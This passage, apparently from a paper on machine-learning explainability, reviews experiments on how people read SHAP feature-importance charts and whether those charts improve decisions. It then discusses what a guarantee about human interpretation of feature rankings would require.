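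In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered experiment with 119 people who work with machine learning. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five set-ups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts income. One group of 25 had SHAP charts. A control group of 25 had no ready-made explanations but could write code and use hints.

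The SHAP group answered 42.4% of the questions correctly and the control group 59.2%. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so pure guessing would have scored 40%. The SHAP group was also more confident in its answers, and it spent about five minutes on the questions, compared with 20 for the control group. The researchers think people who have a chart settle for an answer that looks good enough. Many of the wrong answers fit this explanation, since participants often chose the option that the chart made look most obvious.

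Another group saw plots of an additive model, which show the model's own terms, and scored 44.2%, almost the same as the SHAP group. An explanation that describes the model exactly did not protect its readers either, at least on this task. Two groups with interactive tools did no better, at about 41% and 42%. Kaur, Nori and colleagues had earlier found that data scientists relied too heavily on such tools and took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate.

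The control group may have done better partly because it had extra time and wrote code. The experiment therefore shows that charts can displace careful analysis, but not that the scores themselves caused the wrong answers.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, looked more closely at how people read the charts. They recruited people online with at least a bachelor's degree and analysed answers from 546 of them across two experiments. Participants saw SHAP scores for predicted house prices as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. A waterfall plot stacks the contributions step by step from the average to the prediction, while a force plot lines them up as pushes in opposite directions.

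People did best on basic questions, such as whether a feature was among the top three. They did much worse at saying whether a feature raised or lowered the price, or at adding up several contributions. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked about equally well, and force plots were worst in the first experiment. People who knew more about AI did no better, and in the combined data they were slightly less accurate.

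The most serious mistake, made by about 91% of participants, was to infer from the chart that the predicted price would go up or down if a feature changed. A SHAP score alone doesn't determine this, since the rising, flat and falling models all had the same score. Some participants may have relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices, but that would also be a misreading because the question was about the model.

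Participants also struggled to name the smallest set of features that lifted the price above a given level. Collaris and colleagues found that only 52% would have been right even if the set had not needed to be minimal. Abductive explanations depend on a similar idea of minimality, so people may also find those hard to work out from a chart.

### Do the scores improve decisions?

Understanding a chart matters less if people make good decisions with it anyway. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether they do with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each participant saw the model's risk score, sometimes with one of eight versions of Shapley values and sometimes with no explanation. The screen looked the same for all eight versions, so any differences in results between them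 had to come from the Shapley values.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation, and these estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The effect on confidence was clearer, with three versions raising the odds of a more confident answer by about half. An analyst who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to question the model when it is wrong.

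The version that participants found clearest draws each unknown feature independently from the data. Of the eight versions, it is the closest to the SHAP score with independent inputs, for which most of the known guarantees hold, but it did not reliably improve accuracy either. The usual technical measures of explanation quality also did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

Studies of clinicians have mostly measured whether they accept a system's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP scores or with results alone. Higher acceptance is a benefit only if the advice is right.

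Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts and found them quick to read, though the axis labels and units were unclear to several of them until someone explained. One clinician approved of a chart because it put the expected blood marker first. This approval is weak evidence that the chart describes the model correctly, because a misleading ranking that matched the clinician's expectations would get the same approval.

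In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, and those who used them more tended to be more satisfied. The researchers did not test whether the nurses read the rankings correctly.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) covers experts' views on explanations under European data-protection law. Two participants thought SHAP explanations might be cognitively misleading. Others found the plots confusing. One remarked that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, so a chart can still help people who misread it.

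These studies give good reason to doubt that people read SHAP charts as their designers intend. They don't show how much harm a guarantee would prevent, because none of the three large experiments compared classifiers whose SHAP scores rank an irrelevant feature too high with classifiers whose scores don't.

### What would a guarantee about people need?

A guarantee about people would have to specify a task, because the same correct ranking can help with one task and mislead in another. Suppose a lender requires income, savings and a guarantor, and an applicant has only a guarantor. This is the three-input AND at (0,0,1), so under uniform inputs income and savings tie for first and the guarantor comes last, which satisfies the ranking guarantee. Either of the top two features is a correct answer if the task is to find a reason for the rejection, but an applicant who is trying to get the loan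 and fixes only one of them will be rejected again.

The guarantee would also have to come with instructions for reading the scores. Under the strict guarantee, readers would be told to look only at whether a score is zero. Under the ranking guarantee, they would be told something weaker, that if a feature is one of the reasons for the decision, so is every feature with a longer bar. Neither guarantee lets readers conclude that a longer bar means a stronger reason, or that changing the feature would change the outcome.

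A chart has to show enough scores for readers to use the guarantee. The screen in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study showed only the four features with the largest absolute scores, although one of the datasets had 54 features. Readers of such a screen can't use the strict guarantee to identify all the relevant features, because they can't see which of the others have a score of zero.

Finally, a guarantee would need evidence that people read the scores as instructed. Suppose the exact scores always give the right answer to the task when read that way. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most the chance that the computed scores point to a different answer, plus the chance that the reader doesn't follow the instructions. In the three-input example, scores estimated from ten random orders misrank a feature 11% of the time. If 20% of readers also ignored the instructions, up to 31% of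 the answers could be wrong even though the theorem holds.

To measure how much the guarantee itself helps people, researchers could show one group exact scores from small classifiers that meet the ranking guarantee and another group exact scores from small classifiers that break it, then ask both groups to name a feature that helps to force each prediction. If the first group did no better than the second, the guarantee would have little practical value for that task. A third group could get an abductive explanation in words, such as "rejected because there is no income", to test whether a chart of scores is the best way to give people this information.
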